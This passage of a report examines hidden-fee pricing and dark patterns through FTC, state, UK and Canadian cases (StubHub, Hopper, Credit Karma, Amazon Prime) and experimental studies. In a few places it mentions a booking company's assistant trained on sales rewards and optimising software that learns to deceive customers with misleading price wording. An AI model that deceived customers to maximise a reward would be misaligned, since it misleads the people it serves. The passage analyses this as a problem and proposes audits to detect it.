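Sellers could not charge the two groups different prices. Both groups chose from the same tickets and owed the same fees, and the displays were randomly assigned, so only the display can explain the difference in what they bought. This is stronger proof of materiality than a survey, because several million people were making real decisions with their own money. The result is equally relevant to the European and British tests, which also depend on whether a practice changes people's decisions.

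The experiment is weaker evidence that people were misled, because a display can change a decision without creating a false belief, for example by making the total tedious to work out. The best sign of false beliefs is the number of people who left as soon as the fee appeared. Among those who stayed, if late fees put nobody off buying, roughly 14 of every 114 buyers in the late-fee group, or about one in eight, would not have bought a ticket if they had seen the total at the start. That could well count as the significant minority that the American test requires, but some of those buyers may have understood the price when they paid.

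Injury is harder still to establish. Nobody asked the buyers whether they regretted their purchase, and those who spent more usually got a better seat. Over the following year, buyers in the late-fee group were 3.3 percent less likely to stop using StubHub than buyers in the upfront group, which is not what one would expect if they felt cheated. Blake and colleagues caution that buying a ticket also teaches people that the site is reliable. The difference nearly disappeared among people who had logged in before the experiment, whether or not they then bought anything. Loyalty is also a poor measure of harm from a fee, because people who don't realize they overspent have no reason to leave.

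The experiment also covered only one marketplace, for less than two weeks, and most of its visitors were new to the site. The data came from StubHub, and Tom Blake worked for the research arm of eBay, which owned StubHub at the time. At least one author had disclosed a potentially relevant financial relationship, according to the 2018 version. These ties are less worrying because the results did not make the company look good.

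### Support for the rule and delay in following it

The FTC later used StubHub's 2015 decision to hide its fees again as part of its case against the company. The agency's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) does not mention the experiment, but it says StubHub stopped showing full prices because showing them put it at a disadvantage against competitors that did not.

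A company in that position has a reason to want a rule that binds everyone, and StubHub asked for one. In August 2024, the attorney general of the District of Columbia sued it for revealing mandatory fees only at the end of a purchase process that was often more than a dozen pages long. StubHub replied that its practices were lawful and consistent with the industry's, and that it supported "requiring all-in pricing uniformly across platforms" (Insurance Journal, 2024). It also sent the FTC two comments supporting the federal rule.

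That rule took effect on 12 May 2025. The complaint describes an internal StubHub plan to start complying only after the rule was in force and to finish in phases over two days, with National Football League (NFL) tickets in the final phase. The NFL was due to publish its season schedule on 14 May, which the plan called "a 99th percentile traffic event for us". StubHub's executives and the staff responsible for government relations, design and technology received the plan.

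On 14 May the FTC captured three screens that a buyer would pass through for a pair of tickets to see the Philadelphia Eagles play the Dallas Cowboys:

- The ticket selection screen listed the seats at $236 each, next to a map of the stadium.
- The ticket information screen repeated the $236 and added details of the seats, such as the row and the view.
- The checkout screen listed two tickets at $236, two fees of $59 and the taxes on separate lines, without adding them up. It also gave the buyer a limited time to complete the purchase at a "guaranteed" price.

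With fees, each ticket cost $295 before tax, 25 percent more than the first price shown. The first two screens are ordinary drip pricing. The third is closer to partitioned pricing, which also breaks the rule if the seller shows no total.

The FTC sent its *Warning Letter* (2025) to StubHub's general counsel the same day. The letter repeated the FTC's view that later disclosure "does not cure the initial misrepresentation" and told StubHub to preserve its documents. It also warned of civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, so fewer than 190 violations could cost $10 million. The complaint alleges that StubHub never answered. However, according to *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), the company corrected the displays by the next day.

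In the most damaging document, from June 2025, StubHub staff wrote that the company's figures had at first gone up because competitors were already showing full prices and StubHub was not. They expected StubHub to lose sales or market share now that it showed full prices too, because "Lowest lead-in price wins".

### The settlement and StubHub's reply

The FTC filed its complaint on 9 April 2026, together with a settlement that StubHub had already signed. The complaint charges that StubHub broke the fees rule and, separately, that it deceived people, in violation of Section 5, by implying that the advertised price was what they would pay. The second charge does not depend on the rule.

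The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) requires StubHub to put $10 million into a fund for people who, from 12 to 14 May 2025, bought tickets to US events. Buyers do not have to file a claim. Those whose first price display left out the total get back all their fulfillment and service fees. The others get the same unless the fund runs short, in which case they share what is left in proportion to the fees they paid.

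These refunds go to buyers whether or not they were misled. Some would have bought the same ticket at the full price, and the experiment suggests that they were probably the majority, though it cannot show which buyers they were. Refunding the fee to everyone avoids the need to determine who relied on the first price.

The order also bans StubHub from misrepresenting any fact that matters to buyers about anything it sells. For event tickets and short-term lodging, the order repeats the rule's total-price requirement. Before a buyer agrees to pay, StubHub must also disclose any charges left out of that total, such as taxes, and the final amount due. On a website or in an app, these disclosures must be unavoidable.

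StubHub neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In a statement reported by Front Office Sports in *StubHub to Pay $10M to Settle FTC Case Over NFL Ticket Fees* (2026), it said it had long supported all-in pricing and the case concerned "just three days in May 2025", when some listings may have left out fees. It said it strongly disagreed with the FTC's view but was refunding part of the buyers' fees to address the agency's concerns.

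The three days included one of StubHub's busiest days of the year, and competitors that had complied on time looked more expensive throughout. StubHub estimated that upfront pricing had reduced the North American ticket resale market by a one-time 10 percent, according to *Story Stocks* (2025), a market commentary. The 2015 results imply that a single site's revenue falls by about 17 percent when it moves from late fees to upfront ones. The two figures measure different things, and the 10 percent is a company's explanation to its investors, but both suggest that a large share of sales depended on how StubHub displayed its prices.

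### What a company's own tests can prove

The FTC did not have to prove that StubHub intended to deceive anyone. But under the FTC Act, a company owes civil penalties for breaking a rule only if it knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the rule prohibited what it did. The FTC alleged that StubHub acted knowingly, but the agency ultimately sought refunds and an injunction rather than civil penalties.

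The documents support that allegation to different degrees. The rollout plan is good evidence that StubHub knew it would miss the deadline, but less clear evidence of the motive, since a company might also leave its busiest pages until last for fear of breaking them during a rush. The June document supports the FTC's account of the motive, but staff wrote it after the fact. Ferguson says the complaint accuses executives of deciding that the advantage outweighed the risk of getting caught, but the complaint describes no such calculation. He also argues that StubHub, having tried upfront prices and abandoned them, had "learned firsthand that opaque pricing attracts consumers".

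The experiment would have supported that argument with numbers. A company that runs such a test learns which display sells more. That alone does not show that anyone is misled, because a clearer or more attractive page might also sell more. But StubHub also recorded that many people left when the fee appeared, and that those who went back looked for cheaper seats. A company with those figures has good reason to know that the first price misleads many buyers. If it keeps the display, a regulator who obtains the figures can use them to prove what the company knew.

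The booking company that trained its assistant on sales would have only part of this evidence. It could tell from the rewards which wording sold more rooms, but it would need to examine guests' behavior at checkout to learn why.

The order makes some of this evidence easier to obtain from StubHub in future. The company must create records of its pricing displays for ten years and keep each record for five. These records include a working copy of every version of its website and app, and a record of every material change to how prices appear between browsing and payment. The order does not expressly list A/B test results, so the FTC may have to ask for those separately.

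## Enforcement of total-price rules in the United States, Britain and Canada

The federal rule that the FTC accused StubHub of breaking applies to only two kinds of product. If an American landlord or delivery app advertises a partial price, the FTC generally has to show that the display was deceptive or unfair. Britain and Canada have total-price laws that apply to consumer sales in general.

### What the American rule covers

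In November 2023 the FTC proposed to prohibit hidden mandatory fees in every industry under its authority, but the final rule covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging. The FTC received more than 60,800 comments on the proposal, about 48,000 of them from one mass mailing in support. Restaurants and landlords were among the opponents. In another mass mailing, about 3,800 members of the rental industry argued that landlords can hardly predict every mandatory fee a tenant might incur during a lease.

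The agency still said that hidden fees were common across the economy. It chose these two industries because it had studied drip pricing in them for more than a decade, and because buyers there mostly shop online for identical or nearly identical offers. When two websites sell similar rooms, buyers often care most about the total price.

The rule defines the total price as the most a consumer must pay for the product and anything the seller makes them buy with it. Sellers may leave out government charges, shipping and optional extras, but must disclose them before asking for payment. A staff guide, the FTC's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees Frequently Asked Questions*, gives the example of a resort that charges $199 a night plus a mandatory $39 fee and so must advertise $238.

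The guide, which does not bind the agency, also explains when a supposedly optional fee is mandatory:

- A ticket site that adds 3 percent for credit cards must include the surcharge if it accepts no other practical form of payment.
- A hotel that makes guests pay for towels must include the towels, because guests reasonably expect them with a room.
- A hotel that waives its resort fee only for guests who notice and object must include the fee.

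These examples make it harder for a seller to avoid the rule by renaming a charge. But a hotel can still leave taxes out of its advertised price and add them after a guest has compared prices. Bradley and Feldman's results suggest that airline passengers overlooked taxes that advertised fares left out.

### Why a rule is easier to enforce

If the FTC relied on Section 5 alone to pursue the hotel that charges $180 plus a $45 resort fee, it would have to establish what guests understood the $180 to mean and show that this was likely to mislead a significant minority of reasonable guests. The hotel could try to rebut the presumption that the fee mattered to them. Under the rule, the FTC only has to show that the hotel displayed a price without making the $225 total clear and more prominent. It does not have to prove what guests believed, and the hotel breaks the rule even if they expected a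 fee or saw the total before paying. Applying the rule still takes some judgement, for instance about whether a disclosure is clear or a fee is truly optional.

A rule also makes it easier for the FTC to recover money. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the agency can no longer sue directly for refunds just because a seller violated Section 5. Without a rule, it usually has to first obtain an order in its own proceedings and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If the seller broke a rule, the agency can ask a court to order refunds straight away.

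The direct cost of compliance seems modest for sellers. The FTC estimated it at $527 to $2,011 a year for an American hotel, averaged over ten years. The estimate excludes any bookings a hotel loses because its price no longer looks low, which may be the larger cost to a business that relied on hidden fees.

### Hopper and the fees below the screen

In July 2026 Hopper, a Montreal company whose app sells flights, hotel stays and car rentals, agreed to pay $35 million to settle charges that it had hidden fees. The FTC's complaint describes how the app sold a flight in January 2022. One screen showed a "Total" of $997.85, and on the next the customer could swipe a button to book. Anyone who swiped without scrolling down also paid a $3 tip to Hopper and $25 for a customer-service product called VIP Support, which brought the cost to $1,025.85. Hopper had preselected both extras, and nothing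 visible without scrolling mentioned them.

Unlike StubHub's buyers, who could see the fee before they paid, Hopper's could pay without ever seeing it. Hopper's design was a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users towards choices they would not otherwise make. Hopper's employees used the term themselves. One wrote that "we're tricking users", and another wrote in December 2021 that more than 30 colleagues had been trying to fix the design for over two years.

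Until late 2018, the company charged a mandatory $5 service fee. It then tested several ways of replacing the fee with a tip. The table gives the company's figures for the share of customers who paid the tip in each version.

| | Tip visible on the screen | Tip hidden further down |
|---|---|---|
| Selected in advance | 25% | 75% |
| Not selected in advance | 15% | 8% |

Hopper chose to preselect a tip and hide it from view. Preselecting a visible tip raised the share of customers who paid it by 10 percentage points, and hiding the preselected tip raised the share by another 50 points. If the groups were comparable, about two-thirds of the people who paid the hidden tip would not have paid it had it been visible.

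Later tests had similar results. In August 2023, 36.6 percent of flight customers bought VIP Support when Hopper hid and preselected it. The share fell to 15.7 percent when the preselected fee was visible during booking, and to 1.8 percent when customers could see the fee and had to select it themselves. In a 2021 test, the booking button appeared only after customers had scrolled far enough to see both fees. That design reduced Hopper's revenue by more than $3 per transaction, and Hopper did not adopt it.

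Hopper's tests are better evidence of deception than StubHub's experiment. StubHub's display affected both what buyers believed about a price and how much work it took to compare seats. Hopper's tests varied whether people could see a charge they were free to refuse, and most of those who could see it refused. The difference between the two groups is hard to explain unless many customers in the version that hid the charge did not know what they were paying.

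The FTC alleged that Hopper's hidden fees were unfair because the company took the money without express informed consent. Customers lost money and could avoid the loss only by scrolling down a page that gave no sign they needed to. The FTC also alleged that Hopper's advertising was deceptive because the company had promised "no hidden fees" and prices that included all fees.

The fees rule itself applied to a smaller part of the case, hotel and other lodging bookings since May 2025. By then Hopper was asking for the tip on a separate screen after the customer had swiped to book. The screen offered $1, $5 or $9, and a customer who didn't want to tip had to press an "X" in the corner. The complaint argues that some people might not notice the "X" or might fear that it would cancel their booking. In 2023, employees had discussed adding a "No thanks" button, but Hopper left it out.

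Another charge concerned Hopper's use of the word "deposit". Hopper sold Price Freeze, which let customers pay to hold a price while they decided whether to book. At first it put this payment towards the booking. It stopped doing so for flights in March 2022 but often kept calling the payment a "deposit". Its own research found that both old and new customers still thought the payment was a deposit a year later, and 45 percent of customers wrongly believed it was refundable. Price Freeze also covered price increases only up to a limit, and 62 percent of customers did not know there was one. A total-price display would not have corrected the word "deposit", so the FTC had to rely on what customers would take the word to mean.

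### What Hopper paid and what it earned

Hopper dismissed the case as concerning "outdated, ticky-tacky issues". It said it had introduced the practices during the pandemic and ended them in mid-2023, according to McLauchlan (2026), in *Hopper to pay $35 million USD to settle US FTC suit*. The complaint only partly supports this. According to the complaint, Hopper suspended the fees for a time in 2023 but brought them back late that year, still preselected but now visible. The complaint's images of the later tip screen date from September 2025.

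The FTC will use the $35 million to compensate consumers. The settlement also requires Hopper to obtain express informed consent before it adds any fee, and bans it from misrepresenting a fee as a "tip" or "deposit", according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Settles with Hopper Over Hidden Fee Practices*. If a booking falls through or a customer cancels it, Hopper must automatically refund the related fees unless it clearly disclosed that they were non-refundable. Previously, it often refunded them only to customers who noticed the charges and named each one when asking for a refund.

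From 2021 to 2023, Hopper collected about $18.0 million in tips and $67.6 million in VIP Support fees, or $85.6 million together. The settlement comes to about 41 percent of that. The full amount would overstate the harm, since some customers wanted VIP Support and others got refunds. But the tests allow a rough estimate of what Hopper gained by hiding the fees:

tips: $18.0m × (75 − 25) / 75 ≈ $12m

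VIP Support: $67.6m × (36.6 − 15.7) / 36.6 ≈ $39m

On these figures, about $51 million depended on hiding the preselected fees. That estimate is probably somewhat high, because the fees were visible by late 2023 and the VIP Support test covered only flights. It would be higher if the comparison were with fees that customers had to select themselves. Either way, Hopper may well have paid less than it gained.

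The FTC might have recovered less at trial. Its complaint bases the claim for consumer redress on violations of the fees rule, which did not exist when Hopper earned most of this money. By settling, the agency obtained $35 million without having to show that a court could award it.

### Rent, groceries and hospital bills

In other industries the FTC has relied mainly on Section 5. Two large landlords settled charges that they had advertised monthly rents without mandatory fees. Invitation Homes, which rents out single-family houses, agreed to pay $48 million in September 2024. The FTC alleged that it also described the fees in confusing language that was hard to find. Greystar, an apartment company, agreed to a $24 million settlement with the FTC and Colorado in December 2025. The agency had sued Greystar under its previous chair, Lina Khan, as Kim, Patterson and Bridges (2025) point out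 in *Greystar’s $24 Million Settlement Signals FTC Crackdown on Hidden Rental Fee*, and it continued the case after the change of administration.

A mandatory fee left out of the advertised rent harms a tenant more than a similar fee harms a hotel guest, because the tenant pays it every month. If a landlord advertises rent of $1,800 a month and adds $100 in mandatory monthly charges, the tenant pays $1,200 a year more than the advertised rent. Tenants who discover the fee after moving in also cannot leave as easily as a hotel guest.

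FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded to the Greystar case by telling his staff to draft a rule for rental housing, according to Hudson Cook's *FTC Settles with Institutional Apartment Operator Over Fee Disclosures*. The agency announced a first step in January 2026 and took public comments until 13 April. Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026) explains that a rule would let the FTC seek civil penalties and make it easier to recover money for tenants. Landlords will probably repeat their objection about unpredictable fees, which is stronger for charges that depend on what a tenant does, such as late-payment fees, than for a fixed monthly fee the landlord already knows.

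Disputes over food delivery often concerned the delivery charge. The FTC alleged that Instacart, a grocery-delivery company, advertised "free delivery" on a customer's first three orders but added a mandatory service fee that it disclosed only at checkout. In December 2025 Instacart agreed to pay $60 million. Hudson Cook's *FTC Settles with Grocery Delivery Provider Over Deceptive Advertising and Subscription Practices* notes that the case also covered a satisfaction guarantee and the sale of subscriptions, so not all of that sum relates to the delivery claim. Grubhub, which delivers restaurant meals, had settled a year earlier for $25 million over allegations that it misled people about the cost of delivery.

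A company that calls one charge "delivery" and another "service" can truthfully list the delivery charge as zero. The customer still pays extra to have groceries delivered, so the net impression of "free delivery" is false. A total-price rule like the one for hotels might not cover such an advertisement, because under the staff guide a seller who makes a general offer such as "50% off" doesn't have to show a total unless it gives a price for a particular product.

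Several more recent matters are unresolved. On 5 October 2026 the FTC (2026) announced letters warning hospitals against deceptive pricing. The letters do not establish that any hospital broke the law. Two days later, Godoy and Oladipo (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Priceline owner to face FTC action over affiliate’s hotel ads, sources say* that the agency was preparing a case against Booking Holdings. The case concerns advertisements that appear to lead to a hotel's own website but lead to another company's, where customers often pay more. The misleading detail would be the seller's identity, which an accurate total price would not reveal.

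According to Newsroom America, the FTC and nine states sued Toast, a restaurant software company, at the end of October, alleging hidden and unauthorized fees, among other practices. In mid-November, Money Talks News' *The FTC Just Went After 3 Companies for Hidden Fees* (2026) described fees in the rent, a 99-cent fee on a takeaway order, and fees behind a pop-up.

### State laws that go further

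Some states have adopted the general rule that the FTC gave up. California's SB 478 covers goods and services beyond tickets and lodging, and prohibits advertising a price that omits mandatory fees other than taxes and fees a government imposes on the transaction. California later allowed restaurants and bars to list a service charge separately if they display it on the menu, which met one of the objections restaurants had raised against the federal proposal. Diners who read the menu learn about the charge before ordering but still have to add it to the price themselves.

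The federal rule leaves stricter state laws in place, so a hotel in California must comply with both. A company that sells across the country may find it simplest to show full prices everywhere. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Prioritizes Hidden Fees in Rental Housing Markets* (2026), a number of states have recently passed fee laws that cover many industries.

States also bring cases over fees that buyers could in theory refuse. Two hotel-booking companies agreed to pay nearly $1.1 million after Washington's attorney general accused them of deceptively adding a "refund protection fee" to reservations, according to Law360's *Hotel Booking Cos. Ink $1.1M Deal To End Wash. AG's Suit*.

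### When the total differs from person to person

An accurate total price can still surprise buyers if the seller has set it for them personally. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on personalized pricing, in which a company uses personal data to estimate what each customer is willing to pay. The agency warned that the practice could break the law because people expect a price to be the same for everyone, according to CBS News' *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law*.

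This reasoning supports a duty to disclose more readily than a ban. If the deception is the mistaken belief that everyone pays the same, a seller can correct it by clearly telling customers that their data affected the price. To prohibit a disclosed personal price, the FTC would need another theory, such as unfairness, which requires showing an injury that customers could not reasonably avoid. Customers who know about the practice can shop elsewhere, at least if some competitors do not use it.

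The FTC is still gathering facts. In October it ordered Delta Air Lines, Walmart and other companies to provide information on whether they use personal data to set individual prices (Williams, 2026, *FTC orders Delta, Walmart and others to disclose*).

### Britain's power to fine

The British total-price requirement has no list of covered industries. If a trader cannot reasonably calculate the whole price in advance, the 2024 Act requires the trader to explain how it will be calculated. This partly answers the American landlords, since a business that can't predict a charge can still tell customers what it will depend on.

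The Act also gave the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition and consumer regulator, the power to enforce consumer law itself. Previously, it had to ask a court to do so. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide whether a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The company can appeal to a court.

In November 2025 the CMA opened its first investigations under these powers, into eight businesses. It investigated five over how they presented compulsory charges: the ticket sites StubHub and viagogo, the AA and BSM driving schools, and Gold's Gym. The other three were retailers, investigated over practices that included time-limited offers and pre-selected extras. The CMA also sent advisory letters to 100 other businesses. Opening an investigation does not mean that a company has broken the law, but the CMA could fine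 any of the eight without first going to court.

### Canada and the Cineplex booking fee

Canada's Competition Act treats a price as false or misleading if it is "not attainable due to fixed obligatory charges or fees". The test is whether anyone could have bought the product at that price. As with the American rule, the authorities do not have to prove separately that buyers formed a false belief.

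Cineplex, Canada's largest cinema chain, began charging most customers up to C$1.50 a ticket to book online in June 2022. The Competition Bureau, which enforces the Competition Act, brought a case before the Competition Tribunal. Cineplex argued that it disclosed the fee on the page where people chose their tickets, and that they could avoid it by buying at the cinema. In September 2024 the Tribunal ruled against Cineplex. The page first showed a price without the fee, and people had to scroll down to find the fee. The first price was available at the box office but not online.

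The Tribunal imposed a penalty of almost C$39 million, which matched what the fee had brought in up to December 2023. Cineplex appealed.

Cineplex's fee may have changed few purchases, which is a possible objection to this result. In the German cinema experiment, hiding a larger surcharge did not change ticket sales. A fixed rule will sometimes penalize a display that has little effect on what people buy, but the regulator can bring a case without an experiment, and sellers know in advance which price to show.

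### Warnings, penalties and missing precedents

Warnings have worked better when they came with a clear rule. In November 2012, FTC staff sent letters warning hotels and online travel agents that their price quotes might be deceptive because they left out resort fees. More than a decade later, travel agents were still complaining to the agency about hidden resort fees. StubHub, by contrast, corrected its displays within a day of a letter that cited a specific rule and a penalty for each violation. One company's response is limited evidence, especially as StubHub had already planned to comply.

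The size of the penalty matters because a seller can weigh it against the income from a hidden fee. If a company gains $50 million from the fee and sees a one-in-two chance of getting caught, the practice stays profitable on average unless the penalty is at least $100 million. Cineplex's penalty equalled its income from the fee over a particular period, so a penalty of that size would deter only a company that was sure of getting caught. Hopper paid less than half of its fee income. A British fine can exceed the gain because the maximum depends on the company's whole turnover, though a high maximum deters companies only if they believe the CMA will use it.

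Another gap is that American settlements bind the companies that sign them without a court deciding whether the practice was illegal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to the fees rule on this ground, arguing that the FTC had cited no case in which late disclosure of a fee was itself held to be unfair or deceptive. The FTC pointed to older decisions. In 1964 it had ordered a seller to stop advertising a price when buyers had to pay more to get the goods. In 1973 it ruled against a car-rental company called "Dollar-A-Day", whose mileage, insurance and other mandatory charges made it impossible to rent a car for a dollar a day. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in 1975.

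Those decisions are good support for cases about a misleading first price, but they are less useful for cases about a preselected tip or a payment that a company still calls a "deposit" after it has stopped treating it as one. A court recently ruled for the FTC in a case over an online bill-payment firm's advertisements and poorly disclosed fees, but under a separate law on online charges, according to Orrick's *FTC announces proposed $2.1M settlement over allegedly misleading bill-payment advertisements and fees* (2026). An assistant's answer is more likely to mislead through a word like "deposit" than through a missing total, and the Hopper settlement gives courts no ruling to follow on such wording.

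## Credit Karma and Amazon Prime: interfaces tuned by testing what people click

Hopper kept calling a payment a "deposit" after its own research showed that customers misunderstood the word. In 2022 the FTC had settled a case with Credit Karma over another misleading word, "pre-approved", in which it used the company's own A/B test as evidence. Credit Karma shows people their credit scores and recommends credit cards and other financial products.

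### "Pre-approved" at Credit Karma

Credit Karma's members had good reason to think it knew whether they would get a card. They gave it personal details when they signed up, and it held more than 2,500 data points on each of them, including information about their income and credit. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022), describes emails that congratulated members on being pre-approved for an American Express card, above an "Apply now" button. More than 20 lines below the button, a footnote said that the member had met certain criteria but that this did not guarantee approval.

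The card companies had not approved these members, and for many of the offers they turned down almost a third of applicants. They also made a "hard inquiry" into each applicant's credit report, which could lower the credit scores even of people they turned down.

Credit Karma had compared two versions of the claim, and more members clicked when told they were pre-approved than when told their odds of approval were "Excellent". The public version of the complaint blacks out the size of the increase but quotes the company's explanation that the word "pre-approved" gave people "certainty".

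Like StubHub's experiment, the test is good evidence of materiality but does not prove deception by itself. The FTC relied on the refusals, and on one card company's statement that it did not pre-approve anyone through Credit Karma, to show that the claim was false. If Credit Karma's explanation is right and people clicked because they felt certain, and the card companies had promised nothing, then the extra clicks came from a false belief.

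Other documents showed that Credit Karma knew about the confusion. It trained customer-service staff to expect questions from people who had been refused a pre-approved card. One employee agreed with a customer that if people only had a good chance of approval, "then we should call it that".

The losing version, which described applicants' odds as excellent, may also have been inaccurate. If a card company refuses almost a third of applicants, many people would not call their odds excellent. Some of Credit Karma's emails said that 90 percent of pre-approved applicants got the card, which the FTC alleged was also false. An A/B test can identify the more effective version of a claim even if every version is misleading.

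Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million for people who had wasted time on applications, and all five commissioners voted for the settlement (FTC, 2022). The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The final order, *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC*, took effect in January 2023. It prohibits misleading claims about approval or the odds of approval, and requires the company to have a reasonable basis for any such claim at the time it is made. Unlike StubHub's later order, it also expressly requires the company to keep records of A/B tests, surveys, interviews and eye-tracking studies.

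The law firm Venable (2022) called this record-keeping requirement a potentially worrisome sign that the FTC treats test results as evidence of misconduct or bad motive. It also objected that the complaint gave no legal basis for making Credit Karma pay. The first concern would be serious if the FTC had relied on the click rates alone, because online businesses routinely test which version of a page gets more clicks. But the agency also had the refusals, the complaints and the company's own account of why the word worked.

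### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime is a membership that includes free shipping and video streaming. It costs $139 a year or $14.99 a month in the United States, and it renews until the member cancels. In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people without their consent and then made it hard for them to cancel.

According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon offered Prime during checkout to people who were trying to buy something else. A prominent button accepted the offer and promised free delivery. To refuse, shoppers had to find a less prominent link saying they did not want free shipping. In some cases, the button that completed a purchase did not make clear that it would also start a subscription.

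Joining Prime took one or two clicks. Leaving took at least six, over four pages with 15 options. Amazon's employees called this process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the Trojan War. Business Insider reported in 2022, based on internal documents, that cancellations had fallen by 14 percent at one point in 2017, after Amazon introduced the process. Some members may have changed their minds when Amazon reminded them of the benefits or offered them a cheaper plan, so that figure does not show how many wanted to leave and failed. But the FTC alleged that Amazon's leaders had slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier, because those changes reduced the company's income.

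The FTC relied on Section 5 and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law. ROSCA applies to online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to further charges, as in most subscriptions. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

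Under ROSCA, as under a total-price rule, the FTC has less to prove about what customers believed. On 17 September 2025, shortly before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had violated the law by taking Prime subscribers' billing information before it disclosed the terms. That ruling depended only on the order in which Amazon had asked for the information and disclosed the terms. He left the jury to decide whether customers had knowingly consented and whether cancelling was simple.

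Amazon settled before the jury reached a verdict. The settlement came on 25 September, the second day of a trial expected to last 30 days, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1 billion and up to $1.5 billion in refunds. According to B99.9 FM's *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case over Prime enrollment*, people could qualify for a refund if they had struggled to cancel, or if they had unknowingly joined between June 2019 and June 2025 through certain sign-up pages, including one called "Single Page Checkout".

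Amazon paid some refunds automatically, to people who had joined through one of these pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. Someone who pays for a membership and hardly uses it may not know that they have it. Low use is a rough measure of whether someone meant to join, since a person can sign up by mistake and then use the free shipping, or sign up on purpose and forget about it. But it allowed Amazon to pay many people without asking them what they had understood years earlier.

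The settlement also requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime and to let members cancel the same way they joined. An independent monitor will check that Amazon complies. According to California Insider, Amazon said these requirements largely matched the process it had already used for several years.

Amazon and the two executives the FTC sued with it did not admit guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). Amazon said that it and its executives "have always followed the law", according to Smith's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (2025). That statement is hard to reconcile with the judge's ruling eight days earlier, but the FTC's allegations about consent and cancellation remain unproven. The full $2.5 billion equals less than three weeks of Amazon's subscription revenue, which exceeded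 $12 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

### How well mild and aggressive designs work

Amazon's figures come from a real business, but they mix people whom the design trapped with people whom it persuaded. The legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz measured the effect of such designs in a controlled experiment, published as *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). Researchers had already found dark patterns on many websites, which implies that the patterns work but does not prove it, as Strahilevitz (2022) pointed out in a presentation of the same name.

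The participants were American adults, chosen to resemble the online population in age, race, education and other respects. They answered questions about privacy in what seemed to be an ordinary survey. At the end, the researchers told them that they had been signed up for a data protection plan, which would charge a monthly fee after a free trial. No such plan existed. What varied was how hard it was to refuse:

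- The control group could simply accept or decline.
- In the mild version, the choice was between accepting, which was marked as recommended, and "Other options". People who chose the latter then had to say that they did not want to protect their data, and to give a reason.
- The aggressive version added several pages of information that people could not skip straight away, and a confusingly worded final question.

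In the control group, 11.3 percent of people accepted the plan, compared with 25.8 percent under the mild design and 41.9 percent under the aggressive one. So more than half of those who accepted under the mild design, and almost three-quarters under the aggressive one, would have refused if they had simply been asked. Luguri and Strahilevitz also varied the monthly fee and found that it mattered much less than the design.

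People with less education were more likely to give in to the mild design. This matters for the legal tests because a design can mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers even if most graduates see through it. Only the aggressive design made people angry, so a company that worries about its reputation has a reason to avoid the most aggressive designs, but it could still use a mild one that more than doubles its sales.

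A second experiment tested individual techniques. Hiding information, asking trick questions and putting obstacles in the way of refusal were among the most effective. The first two work mainly by misleading people about what they are agreeing to. Obstacles can work even on people who understand the offer, as the Amazon cancellation process may have done.

The participants never paid anything, and they had no prior interest in the plan. In a real purchase, some would have noticed the charge on their bank statements and cancelled. The experiment is better evidence of how designs compare than of how much money people lose to them.

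### Willis on deception that nobody designed

Employees at Credit Karma and Amazon read their test results and decided how to respond. A company can also let software decide. Lauren Willis's 2020 law review article *Deception by Design* argues that this will lead to deception even if nobody at the company wants it.

Businesses program these systems to maximize profit, so the software selects whichever version of an advertisement or checkout page earns more. As with the booking company's assistant, nothing in that goal rules out a version that earns more by confusing people, so the software will end up deceiving customers if doing so is profitable.

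Dickinson's argument in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) does not depend on advanced AI. She gives the example of a company that swaps the "yes" and "no" buttons on a form for joining its mailing list. More people sign up because they press the wrong button, and a designer who looks only at the number of sign-ups would think the new form was better. Dickinson recommends interviewing users or tracking their eye movements to find out why a version performed better.

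According to Willis, automated design also makes deception harder to prove. There may be no emails about tricking users, because nobody intended to trick them. Courts usually consider how a reasonable person would understand a particular advertisement, but software can show a different version to each narrow group of customers, at the moment they are most likely to respond. A judge or test subject who looks at the page later is not in the same situation. There may also be thousands of versions, too many to test even a representative sample.

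Willis therefore suggests that courts look at what customers believe instead of at individual pages. If a company's customers hold false beliefs about material facts, such as what they are paying or whether they have bought anything, courts could presume that the company caused those beliefs. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that the beliefs came from somewhere else. Alternatively, courts could treat profiting from customers' confusion as an unfair practice, whoever caused it. Willis argues that courts could do either without new legislation, and that companies would then have to program their software to make money only in ways that leave customers with accurate beliefs.

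*Customer Confusion Audits* (Willis, Hastak and King, 2018), a report for Australia's financial regulator, proposes a way to check this. Independent experts would test a representative sample of a company's customers on a few key facts, such as the cost and limits of what they bought. The company would break the law if the share of confused customers exceeded a set maximum.

Such a limit could change which wording the booking company uses. Of every 1,000 users, 60 booked after reading the $180 wording and 50 after reading the $225 wording. Suppose an audit finds that 20 of the 60 thought they would pay $180, while only 2 of the 50 were wrong about the price. That makes 33 percent of customers confused in one case and 4 percent in the other, so a maximum of 10 percent would rule out the $180 wording. The company could also build the audit into its software, by deducting an amount c, measured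 in bookings, for each confused customer. The $225 wording would then score higher if:

50 − 2c > 60 − 20c, which means c > 0.56

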